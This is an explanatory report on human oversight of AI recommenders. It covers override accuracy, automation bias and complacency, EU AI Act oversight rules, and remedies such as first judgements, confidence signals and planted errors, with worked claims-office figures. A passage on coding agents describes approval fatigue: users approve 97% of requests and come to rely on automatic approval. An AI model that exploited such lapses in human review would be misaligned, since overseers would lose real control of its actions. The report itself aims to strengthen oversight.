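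Missed court dates and new arrests were 2.4 percentage points more common under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to choose their overrides. The other 10% beat the algorithm. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

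An employer that wants to let only its best people overrule the system may struggle to identify them. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges were skilled, but their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones. The claims office would have the same difficulty. If a handler's overrides were right 56% of the time, the office would need to check about 240 of them to be confident that the true share was above half. At eight overrides a week, that would take 30 weeks.

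Both studies fit a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found across 106 experiments. When the AI was better than the people using it, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which an algorithm's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information.

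### Overrides that caught a fault

The best field evidence in favour of overrides comes from child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, using records of the family's past contact with public services. The highest-risk calls were labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

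The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, in part because live database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers who visited the families later offered services to more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that staff had noticed real signs of risk.

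Staff were worse at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among calls without the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted inflated scores.

The researchers could not test why staff caught so many errors, but they suggest some likely reasons. Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also done the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read those records. The tool also showed only a score. A list of the factors behind it might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records themselves.

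This finding is compatible with the bail study. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs. They found that staff could spot a malfunction, which is easier than making better predictions than a model that is working properly. Overrides are therefore more likely to help when workers can see facts that the system has missed or garbled than when both are making a forecast from the same file.

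### Why workers pass up good advice

A worker who ignores the system's advice may have knowledge that the system lacks. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than others to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more. But workers may also override advice to suit their own preferences, so a high override rate is not evidence of knowledge. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a manager values each applicant at (1 − k)a + kb, where a is the applicant's worth to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the manager, and k is the weight the manager gives b. Managers make more exceptions when they have better private information about a, and also when k is larger. The employer can distinguish these two causes only by looking at how the hires turn out.

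Workers may also give too much weight to a genuine clue. Suppose the system advises paying a claim, and one in ten claims like it is fraudulent. The customer hesitates on the phone, which is twice as common in fraudulent claims as in sound ones. The odds of fraud double from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. If paying a fraudulent claim costs the same as investigating a sound one, the handler should still pay, and would be wrong to treat the hesitation as proof. If the first mistake costs £1,500 and the second £300, investigating is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above about 17%, so the handler should investigate even though the claim is probably sound.

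Judges who did worse than the algorithm gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues suggest that training could direct judges towards relevant facts that the algorithm lacks.

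Workers may also worry about how following the advice will look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested this by hiring 450 US freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. The freelancers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could switch to it if it differed. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, that a human resources specialist would review their work, and that 30% of them would be invited back at double the pay.

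In one group, the specialist would see only how many answers were right. In the other, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Making this visible cut switching from 30.5% to 26.2% of cases, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers in the second group took slightly longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch. Both groups would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation.

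Almog had told the freelancers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same job with the same AI. A third group learned that the specialist also knew about their good record on the platform, and they held back just as much. When Almog asked workers which quality they wanted mentioned in their public feedback, those whose use of AI might be disclosed were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgement.

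Their fear was justified. Returning freelancers who rated one another marked down three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they could earn money by picking accurate partners. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should keep their own answer when they are more than 85% sure of it. If each switch counts against the worker a third as much as an error, that threshold falls to about 52%.

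Concern about how a decision will look can also push workers towards the advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges face less blame if something goes wrong after they follow official advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow advice to detain, though pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

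The claims office should therefore assess handlers on verified decisions and keep their individual adherence rates away from anyone who decides their pay or promotion. Telling managers to disregard the rates would probably not be enough, since Almog's freelancers held back even though the evaluator had instructions to consider only accuracy. The developers still need the record of overrides, though not the handlers' names.

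### Ways to divide the decisions

An office can let handlers override anything, make them justify each override, let the system decide some claims without them, or send them only the claims on which the system has low confidence. To compare these options, the office needs to know where overrides help. The table below divides claims from the same typical week by the system's confidence.

| System's confidence | Claims | Advice right | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Right with handlers |
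|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 585 | 5 | 15 | 575 |
| Middle | 300 | 255 | 18 | 14 | 259 |
| Low | 100 | 60 | 22 | 6 | 76 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 45 | 35 | 910 |

When handlers can overrule the system freely, the office gets 910 claims right. If the system decided the 600 high-confidence claims by itself, the office would get 920 right, and handlers would have 600 fewer claims to read. If the system decided the middle group as well, the office would get 916 right.

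The four extra right decisions gained by reviewing the middle claims may not be worth their cost. If a handler takes five minutes over each claim and costs £20 an hour, reviewing the 300 middle claims costs £500, or £125 for each extra right decision. Reviewing the 100 low-confidence claims costs £167, or about £10 for each extra right decision. An office where a typical mistake costs £300 should review both groups, but one where it costs £50 should review only the low-confidence claims.

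A case that is hard for the system may be just as hard for the worker, so low confidence alone is not a good reason to refer it to a person. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on "learning to defer", in which the system considers both its own accuracy and the person's before deciding whether to hand over a case. If the system's advice on a group of theft claims is right 70% of the time and handlers are right 60% of the time, referring those claims to handlers leads to more errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a method for medical diagnosis that automates some cases and concentrates doctors' effort on the rest, which was more accurate than either doctors or the system alone.

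Automatic decisions are most dangerous when the system gives high confidence to wrong predictions. A fault in Allegheny's system gave low scores to some high-risk families. Staff investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest scores, and a rule that closed those calls automatically would have left all of these families unvisited. An office that automates its high-confidence claims should keep checking a random sample of them and compare the system's live inputs with the underlying records.

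Requiring a reason or a supervisor's approval discourages overrides without forbidding them. Whether this helps depends on which overrides it prevents. If the claims office's 80 overrides fell to 40, with good and bad ones falling in the same proportion, the net gain would drop from 10 to 5. If the remaining 40 were 30 right and 10 wrong, the net gain would rise to 20. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues on greenhouse-gas figures, making it more work to reject a suggestion reduced both right and wrong overrides and left accuracy about the same. In Allegheny, staff declined to investigate a third of the calls labelled mandatory, so requiring a supervisor's approval evidently does not prevent overrides.

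Requiring workers to explain an override is more likely to help if they have to give specific information. An open text box attracts meaningless entries, as the override records from Saudi hospitals showed. The office could instead ask handlers to name one fact that is missing from the system's data or wrong in it. This kind of knowledge helped staff in Allegheny, and an investigator can check it.

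Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, particularly for managers who make many of them, and cite theoretical work in which a cap is sometimes the best policy. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and silence those who know something useful. A cap also works badly during a malfunction, when workers need to override the system far more often than usual. If handlers reach their limit early in the week, the office should check the system before refusing further overrides.

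### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supplier must build in oversight measures or specify measures for the employer to adopt. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it safely, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

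Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act requires only awareness of automation bias, which a supplier could plausibly achieve with a training session that changes nobody's behaviour. Article 15(4) covers the other half of the feedback loop, in which the system's outputs influence its later inputs. The concern, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that such loops can lead to unlawful discrimination.

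Both duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the delay covers the part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 15. Stand-alone systems in listed areas, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The bank that scores loan applicants and the company that screens job candidates should plan for the 2027 date. An office handling household insurance claims may fall outside the high-risk list and should take advice.

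Article 14 does not require a person to decide every case, so it allows for automatic decisions and referral. A strict cap on overrides seems harder to reconcile with the power to override the system in any particular situation. Employers that automate decisions must also consider Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. With several exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

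### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules depend on people knowing when to overrule an algorithm, an ability that most lack. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress the discretion of the person in charge, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having someone approve every output without reading it. The other two kinds assume that people free to disagree with an algorithm will do so in the right cases.

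Green cites evidence that workers often misjudge when to overrule an algorithm. London police checking live facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden advice to release defendants, and have tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment in which members of the public predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release and whether borrowers would repay. An algorithm's advice made participants more accurate in almost every format tested, but they could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm were, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. Green and Chen caution that judges and loan officers might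 behave differently.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty system acceptable to the public and the courts. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges keep their discretion. When the system then causes harm, the vendor and the agency can shift responsibility to the official who failed to catch the error.

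Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but gives it little weight against the rest. He seems to discount it too quickly, because most of his evidence concerns how well people do on average when a system is working normally, and overrides also protect against the times when it isn't. Suppose the claims handlers were less careful than they are, and each week fixed 45 errors but spoiled 50 right answers. In an ordinary week, the office would lose five right decisions by letting them override. If a fault then cut the share of right suggestions from 90% to 70%, and the handlers corrected and spoiled suggestions at the same rates, they would fix 135 errors and spoil 39 right answers, a net gain of 96 right decisions. Overrides would be worth keeping if such a fault affected more than about one week in 20.

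If the fault were rarer, letting workers overrule the system would cause more errors than it prevented, and data checks may protect against faults with fewer errors. Allegheny's fault wrongly filled some fields with zeros, which a routine comparison of live and stored data could have revealed. A count of right answers also leaves out some reasons for human judgement. Green himself accepts that people are owed a decision that takes account of their circumstances, including those nobody thought to put in a database.

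Green wants governments to keep human oversight rather than hand decisions to machines. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, he would require it to justify that use in writing, with evidence that its staff can do the oversight it promises, and to obtain public approval. Evidence from hiring and bail supports that demand, and evidence from Allegheny suggests that some agencies could meet it.

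A private employer can adopt the first part without a law. Before launch, the claims office would write down how often it expects overrides in each direction to be right, and how often they must be right to break even. If handlers who pay flagged claims are right 60% of the time and the office needs 83%, it should change who makes that decision or what information they see, because reminding handlers to use their judgement would not change their overrides.

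## Keeping workers alert when the advice is usually right

An employer that lets workers overrule a recommender relies on them to notice when it is wrong. This gets harder as the system improves, because a worker who looks for a mistake usually finds none. This can lead to automation complacency and automation bias. But checking everything is wasteful, so the employer first has to decide how much checking it wants.

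### When a check is worth making

A check is worthwhile when the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the cost of that error, exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose a claims handler needs two extra minutes to compare the advice with the file, which costs the office 67p at £20 an hour, and a mistake costs £300. In the typical week, 100 of the 1,000 suggestions are wrong and handlers catch 45% of them. A check therefore has a 4.5% chance of finding an error and is worth an average of £13.50.

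The consequences of a mistake are different for the handler. If only one mistake in ten comes to light, and the handler then spends a day (480 minutes) on explanation and rework, a mistake takes 48 minutes of the handler's time on average. A check therefore saves 4.5% of that, or 2.2 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for better advice.

| Wrong suggestions per 1,000 | Value of a check to the office (cost: 67p) | Value of a check to the handler (cost: 2 minutes) |
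|---|---|---|
| 100 | £13.50 | 2.2 minutes |
| 70 | £9.45 | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | £2.70 | 0.4 minutes |

The office would want handlers to check every claim in all three cases. A handler who considered only their own time would stop checking once fewer than about 93 suggestions in 1,000 were wrong. Most handlers also care about customers and doing the job well, so few would decide this way, but their incentive to check still falls long before the office would want them to stop.

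Handlers also have to estimate the system's error rate from the errors they catch. If 100 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, a handler who catches 45% of errors finds one in about every 22 claims checked. If only 20 are wrong, the same catch rate yields one in about every 111. Handlers never hear about most of the errors they miss, so the system seems more accurate than it is.

### How better advice can lead to worse decisions

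In the typical week, handlers miss 55 of the 100 wrong suggestions. Suppose a new version gives only 70 wrong suggestions, but the handlers become less alert and catch 10% of them instead of 45%. They then miss 63, so the office does worse with the better system. If a later version gives only 20 wrong suggestions and handlers still catch 10%, they miss only 18. At that catch rate, the office does better than it did originally if the system gives fewer than about 61 wrong suggestions per 1,000. These figures leave out correct suggestions that handlers wrongly override, which would probably also become rarer if handlers overrode the system less.

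The developers also get fewer corrections to train on. Handlers supply 45 corrections in the typical week, 7 with the 70-error system and 2 with the 20-error system.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua derives a similar pattern for a recruiter choosing which candidates to interview. The system scores each candidate, and the recruiter works out from the score how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. Checking takes effort worth a fraction C of the value of a right decision and always reveals whether the candidate is suitable, so the recruiter checks only when the chance of error is greater than C. If half of the candidates are suitable and C is 0.2, his formulas give these results.

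| Recommendations that are right | Candidates the recruiter checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 89% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 4.1% |
| 95% | 9% | 1.8% |

The recruiter in this model makes few mistakes when the advice is so poor that they check nearly everyone, or so good that checking hardly matters. They aren't complacent, because they skip a check only when the effort saved outweighs the risk of a mistake. Counting both effort and mistakes, the recruiter gains from each improvement in the advice, but an employer that cares only about the decisions does not always gain.

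### What happened in the flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. They ran two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in which they kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand. An automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and the participants had to spot any that it missed.

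For some people, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at spotting the routine's failures. When watching for malfunctions was the only task, people did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

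The experiment is better evidence about systems whose reliability never changes, and about people with other work to do, than about very reliable machines. It is often used as a warning about such machines, but the constant group included people whose automated routine was consistently poor. A claims office that asks handlers to check advice between phone calls has recreated the harder version of the task, in which people had other work to do.

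In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so a second checker who sees the same advice may not give much protection.

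Alberdi (2009) argues that complacency is too easy an explanation for many of these errors, which may instead come from the complicated ways people make decisions when they are uncertain. How someone uses a computer's help depends on the case, their skills and the computer's design. A handler who reads the whole file and is still persuaded by wrong advice may need better information, while one who never opens the file may need more time or a reason to read it. The office can partly distinguish the two by recording which documents handlers open before they decide.

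### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested his theory by hiring 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications for a software engineering post and chose whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes people's maths results, so he knew which choices were correct. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

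He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told them in the instructions how accurate their system was. Everyone reviewed four applications alone and then eight with whatever help they had been assigned, and learned after each one whether their decision was right. The results include only the last 32 applications, which came without feedback. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

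| Recommendations | Share followed | Time per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% right | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% right | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, but they did not open significantly more of its sections. They made slightly more correct decisions, though the one-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's stronger evidence comes from a ten-point score that also accounts for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Compared with having no AI, the 75% system raised this score by 0.29 points and the 85% system by 0.08, a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with more controls).

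The weaker system mostly helped the experienced recruiters, raising their share of right decisions by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 for the others. But experienced recruiters gained less from the system that was always right, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

These averages imply that recruiters corrected more than nine in ten of the 75% system's errors but only about half of the 85% system's. They also imply that recruiters overrode correct advice on about 23 of every 100 applications with the 75% system, compared with 18 with the 85% system. These are rough estimates, but they fit the theory that people scrutinise a better system less. They also show why the extra scrutiny did so little good. Recruiters using the 75% system overrode correct advice nearly as often as they corrected errors.

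Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the 85% accurate system would have beaten both groups if the employer had accepted its recommendations. The recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so their involvement lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. In Collins's view, they were too alert, and the employer should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

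Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get the best combined performance from workers and AI by using a lower-quality AI. For this task, that choice makes sense only if the firm has to keep a person in the decision. His model also assumes that workers who check always find the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Workers' attention is more valuable when they have information the system lacks, as the child-protection staff in Allegheny County did.

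Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions. One group read that the 85% system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that the 75% system had performed "well" and made "some". The effect might come from this wording and not the numbers. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort.

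### Doctors, cadets and programmers

Fluent language models make wrong advice harder to spot. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

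The researchers gave half of the doctors recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If scores fell only in the three altered cases, they fell by about 28 points there. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of that loss may come from lacking good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. The trial does show that doctors were still quite susceptible to errors in the recommendations after 20 hours of training.

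The US military academy at West Point may have had more success. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 of its cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

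In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials and the public did so in 143 of 1,592, but these totals include many trials where the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

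Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but their comparison of West Point cadets with the public was not randomized. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. A statistical adjustment may not fully account for that, since someone who can identify the aircraft has little reason to follow wrong advice.

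The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. But this figure appears to include everyone whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch, so it is not good evidence that people distrust AI.

Programmers who supervise coding agents face the same problem hundreds of times a week. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company takes this as a sign that approval can become a habit, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine. Someone who read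 every request carefully might approve nearly as many.

According to a jc-aiwiki summary of data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, although someone who no longer approves steps has to interrupt the agent to correct it.

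Growing trust doesn't explain all of this shift. At the time, the agent asked about every action by default, and Anthropic notes, in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product. The figures also don't show whether experienced users caught more of the agent's mistakes, because Anthropic would need to know which actions were mistakes to measure that.

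### Asking for a first judgement

Workers who decide before seeing the advice have to look at the case, and can notice when the advice differs from their own decision. Deciding first does not eliminate automation bias, however. Everyone in the aircraft experiment answered before seeing the recommendation, and members of the public still adopted wrong AI advice in nearly one in five of the cases where it was offered.

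The benefit of having workers make a first judgement before they see the advice is hard to measure from existing studies. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. This shows that the chatbot helped, but testing whether the first judgement also helped would require a second group that saw the chatbot's answer immediately.

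The cost is easier to estimate. If a first judgement adds three minutes to a claim, it costs the office £1, so it pays for itself if handlers catch one more £300 mistake in every 300 claims. In a typical week, handlers miss 18 wrong suggestions among the 100 low-confidence claims. First judgements on those claims would cost £100, and catching one more mistake would save £300. On the 600 high-confidence claims, they would cost £600, so handlers would need to catch two of the ten errors they now miss to break even. The office should start with the low-confidence claims and ask for first judgements on only a random sample of the rest. Developers can also use those judgements as blind labels.

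### Showing confidence and reasons

The best measured remedy in these studies is a warning about the individual case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

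Doctors who saw these additions scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the size of the loss in the earlier trial, although the doctors and the model were different. This trial tested the additions together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything. I am inclined to credit the traffic light, because the benchmark figure is an average and doesn't help a doctor decide which case to check.

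Other models may easily catch a planted error, because ChatGPT did not make it by itself. But if all the models make the same mistake, the traffic light will be green when the doctor most needs a warning. Extra model calls cost little compared with a doctor's time, but a hospital should first check how often green recommendations are wrong in its own cases.

A general claim about reliability can also mislead. In the aircraft experiment, cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when they read that the source had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a label that had no bearing on its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless see the cadets' behavior as a sign of good calibration.

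The effect of explanations depends on their form. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

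An explanation is most useful when a worker can check it quickly. If the system shows that it flagged a burst-pipe claim because the policy is new, the handler can look up the customer's history. A bare statement that the claim resembles past frauds gives the handler nothing to look up.

### Planting errors

An office can plant errors among the suggestions and tell handlers it is doing this. A check is then more likely to find an error, and a missed error is more likely to have consequences for the handler. When the system gives 20 wrong suggestions per 1,000, a check takes two minutes but saves the handler only 0.4 minutes on average. Suppose the office plants 40 more errors, handlers who check catch 45% of them, and each miss leads to two hours of refresher training. A check then saves 2.6 minutes on average, which is more time than it takes.

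Planted errors also help managers notice early when handlers become less alert. If the catch rate fell from 45% to 10%, handlers would catch about four of the week's 40 planted errors instead of 18. The test is useful only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the system's real mistakes, so the office should copy errors that investigators have found in earlier advice.

The evidence that this keeps people alert is indirect. People in the flight simulator did better when the routine's reliability kept changing, but the medical trials used planted errors to measure doctors' vigilance, not to improve it. Dell'Acqua also suggests stronger incentives, though small bonuses made no difference in the knapsack and greenhouse-gas experiments.

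The office can limit the harm by planting errors only in old claims that investigators have already settled, so that no customer loses money. Checking 40 such claims a week, at five minutes each, costs £67 in handlers' time. Developers must keep these claims out of the training data, or every planted error that a handler misses will become a false label. Managers should also watch for handlers who become so suspicious that they start overriding good advice. A hospital should likewise use past cases and never plant an error in the advice for a patient who is waiting for treatment.

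### Rotation and fewer requests

Handing a task back to people from time to time can prevent complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established experimental finding and reproduces it in a computer model of human attention. A claims office could switch off the advice for 100 claims a week. If each claim took three minutes longer, the extra time would cost £100, and if handlers were two percentage points less accurate without the advice, they would make two more mistakes, costing £600. Switching off the advice may also help preserve handlers' unaided skill, but on these figures it is expensive if the only aim is to keep them alert.

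Setting aside time for checking may cost less than other ways of keeping workers alert. People in the flight simulator study monitored the system well when they had no other task, so an office could have claims handlers take turns answering the phones while the others review claims without interruption.

Reducing the number of suggestions that need approval can also make checking more worthwhile. If the office lets the system decide the typical week's 600 high-confidence claims, handlers see only the other 400, of which 85 come with wrong advice. The share of wrong advice they see rises from 10% to 21%, although the system is no less accurate. At that week's catch rates, a check would save a handler almost five minutes, compared with 2.2 minutes when they reviewed everything.

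Combining small requests into one larger decision may also help keep workers alert. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of single commands but reject whole plans more often. A plan gives the user something to think about, and a mistake in it can affect everything that follows.

Anthropic has made automatic approval the default for its agent on several types of account. The company reports that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but it sells the agent and benefits when the agent works longer without stopping. An employer that removes approvals needs the same random checks as an office that automates its high-confidence claims.

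## Helping workers learn from the advice

A recruit at the claims office may decide 91% of claims correctly within a few weeks of starting, because the recommender is good. The manager can't tell from this figure whether the recruit has learnt to judge claims or only to accept suggestions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same problem in work with AI generally. Usage data show how well people perform with a system, but give much less evidence of whether they are gaining skill.

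The difference also affects how good the system can become. If handlers correct 45% of wrong suggestions, as in the typical week, repeated retraining settles at 92.0%. If they learnt enough to correct 60%, it would settle at 93.9%. But a recruit who learns only from the recommender will pick up its mistakes as well as its correct advice, as people did after working with the network that labelled too many faces as sad. To correct more of its errors, the recruit also needs to learn from customers, colleagues, investigators' findings or their own reasoning.

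### Support agents with suggested replies

The most detailed field evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions from small US businesses by chat. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's language models suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Its developers had trained it on past conversations labelled with their outcomes and whether the agent was a top performer. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

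The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because its budget was limited and only two people ran the training sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. The researchers could therefore compare the change in agents' work after they got the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it. Managers chose who went first, which might have distorted the comparison. However, an analysis based on when each team started found a larger gain, and 22 agents the company had picked at random for a pilot improved by a similar amount.

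With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, or 0.30 more than the earlier average of 1.97. They finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of issues they resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted the best agents or led them to accept adequate replies instead of writing better ones, which could also leave later versions of the assistant with fewer good examples to learn from.

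New agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 issues per hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve because they can't distinguish learning from following recommendations. The similarity between the chats of high-skilled and low-skilled agents also rose, from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The weaker agents may have learnt to write like the stronger ones, or both groups may have pasted the same suggestions.

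Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of agents followed between 23% and 50%. Agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month became 10% more productive, while those who followed the most became nearly 25% more productive. Adherence rose over time, especially among experienced agents, who had been more sceptical at first. It rose just as quickly among the most skilled agents, although they had little to gain.

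### What happened when the suggestions stopped

To test whether workers had learned from the assistant, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during software outages, when it gave no suggestions. The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, an engineer caused one by crashing the system with a load test.

During outages, when agents had to work without the assistant, those who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. Those who had used it for three months were faster. The improvement was concentrated among agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month. Agents who had followed few were no faster during outages, even after long access.

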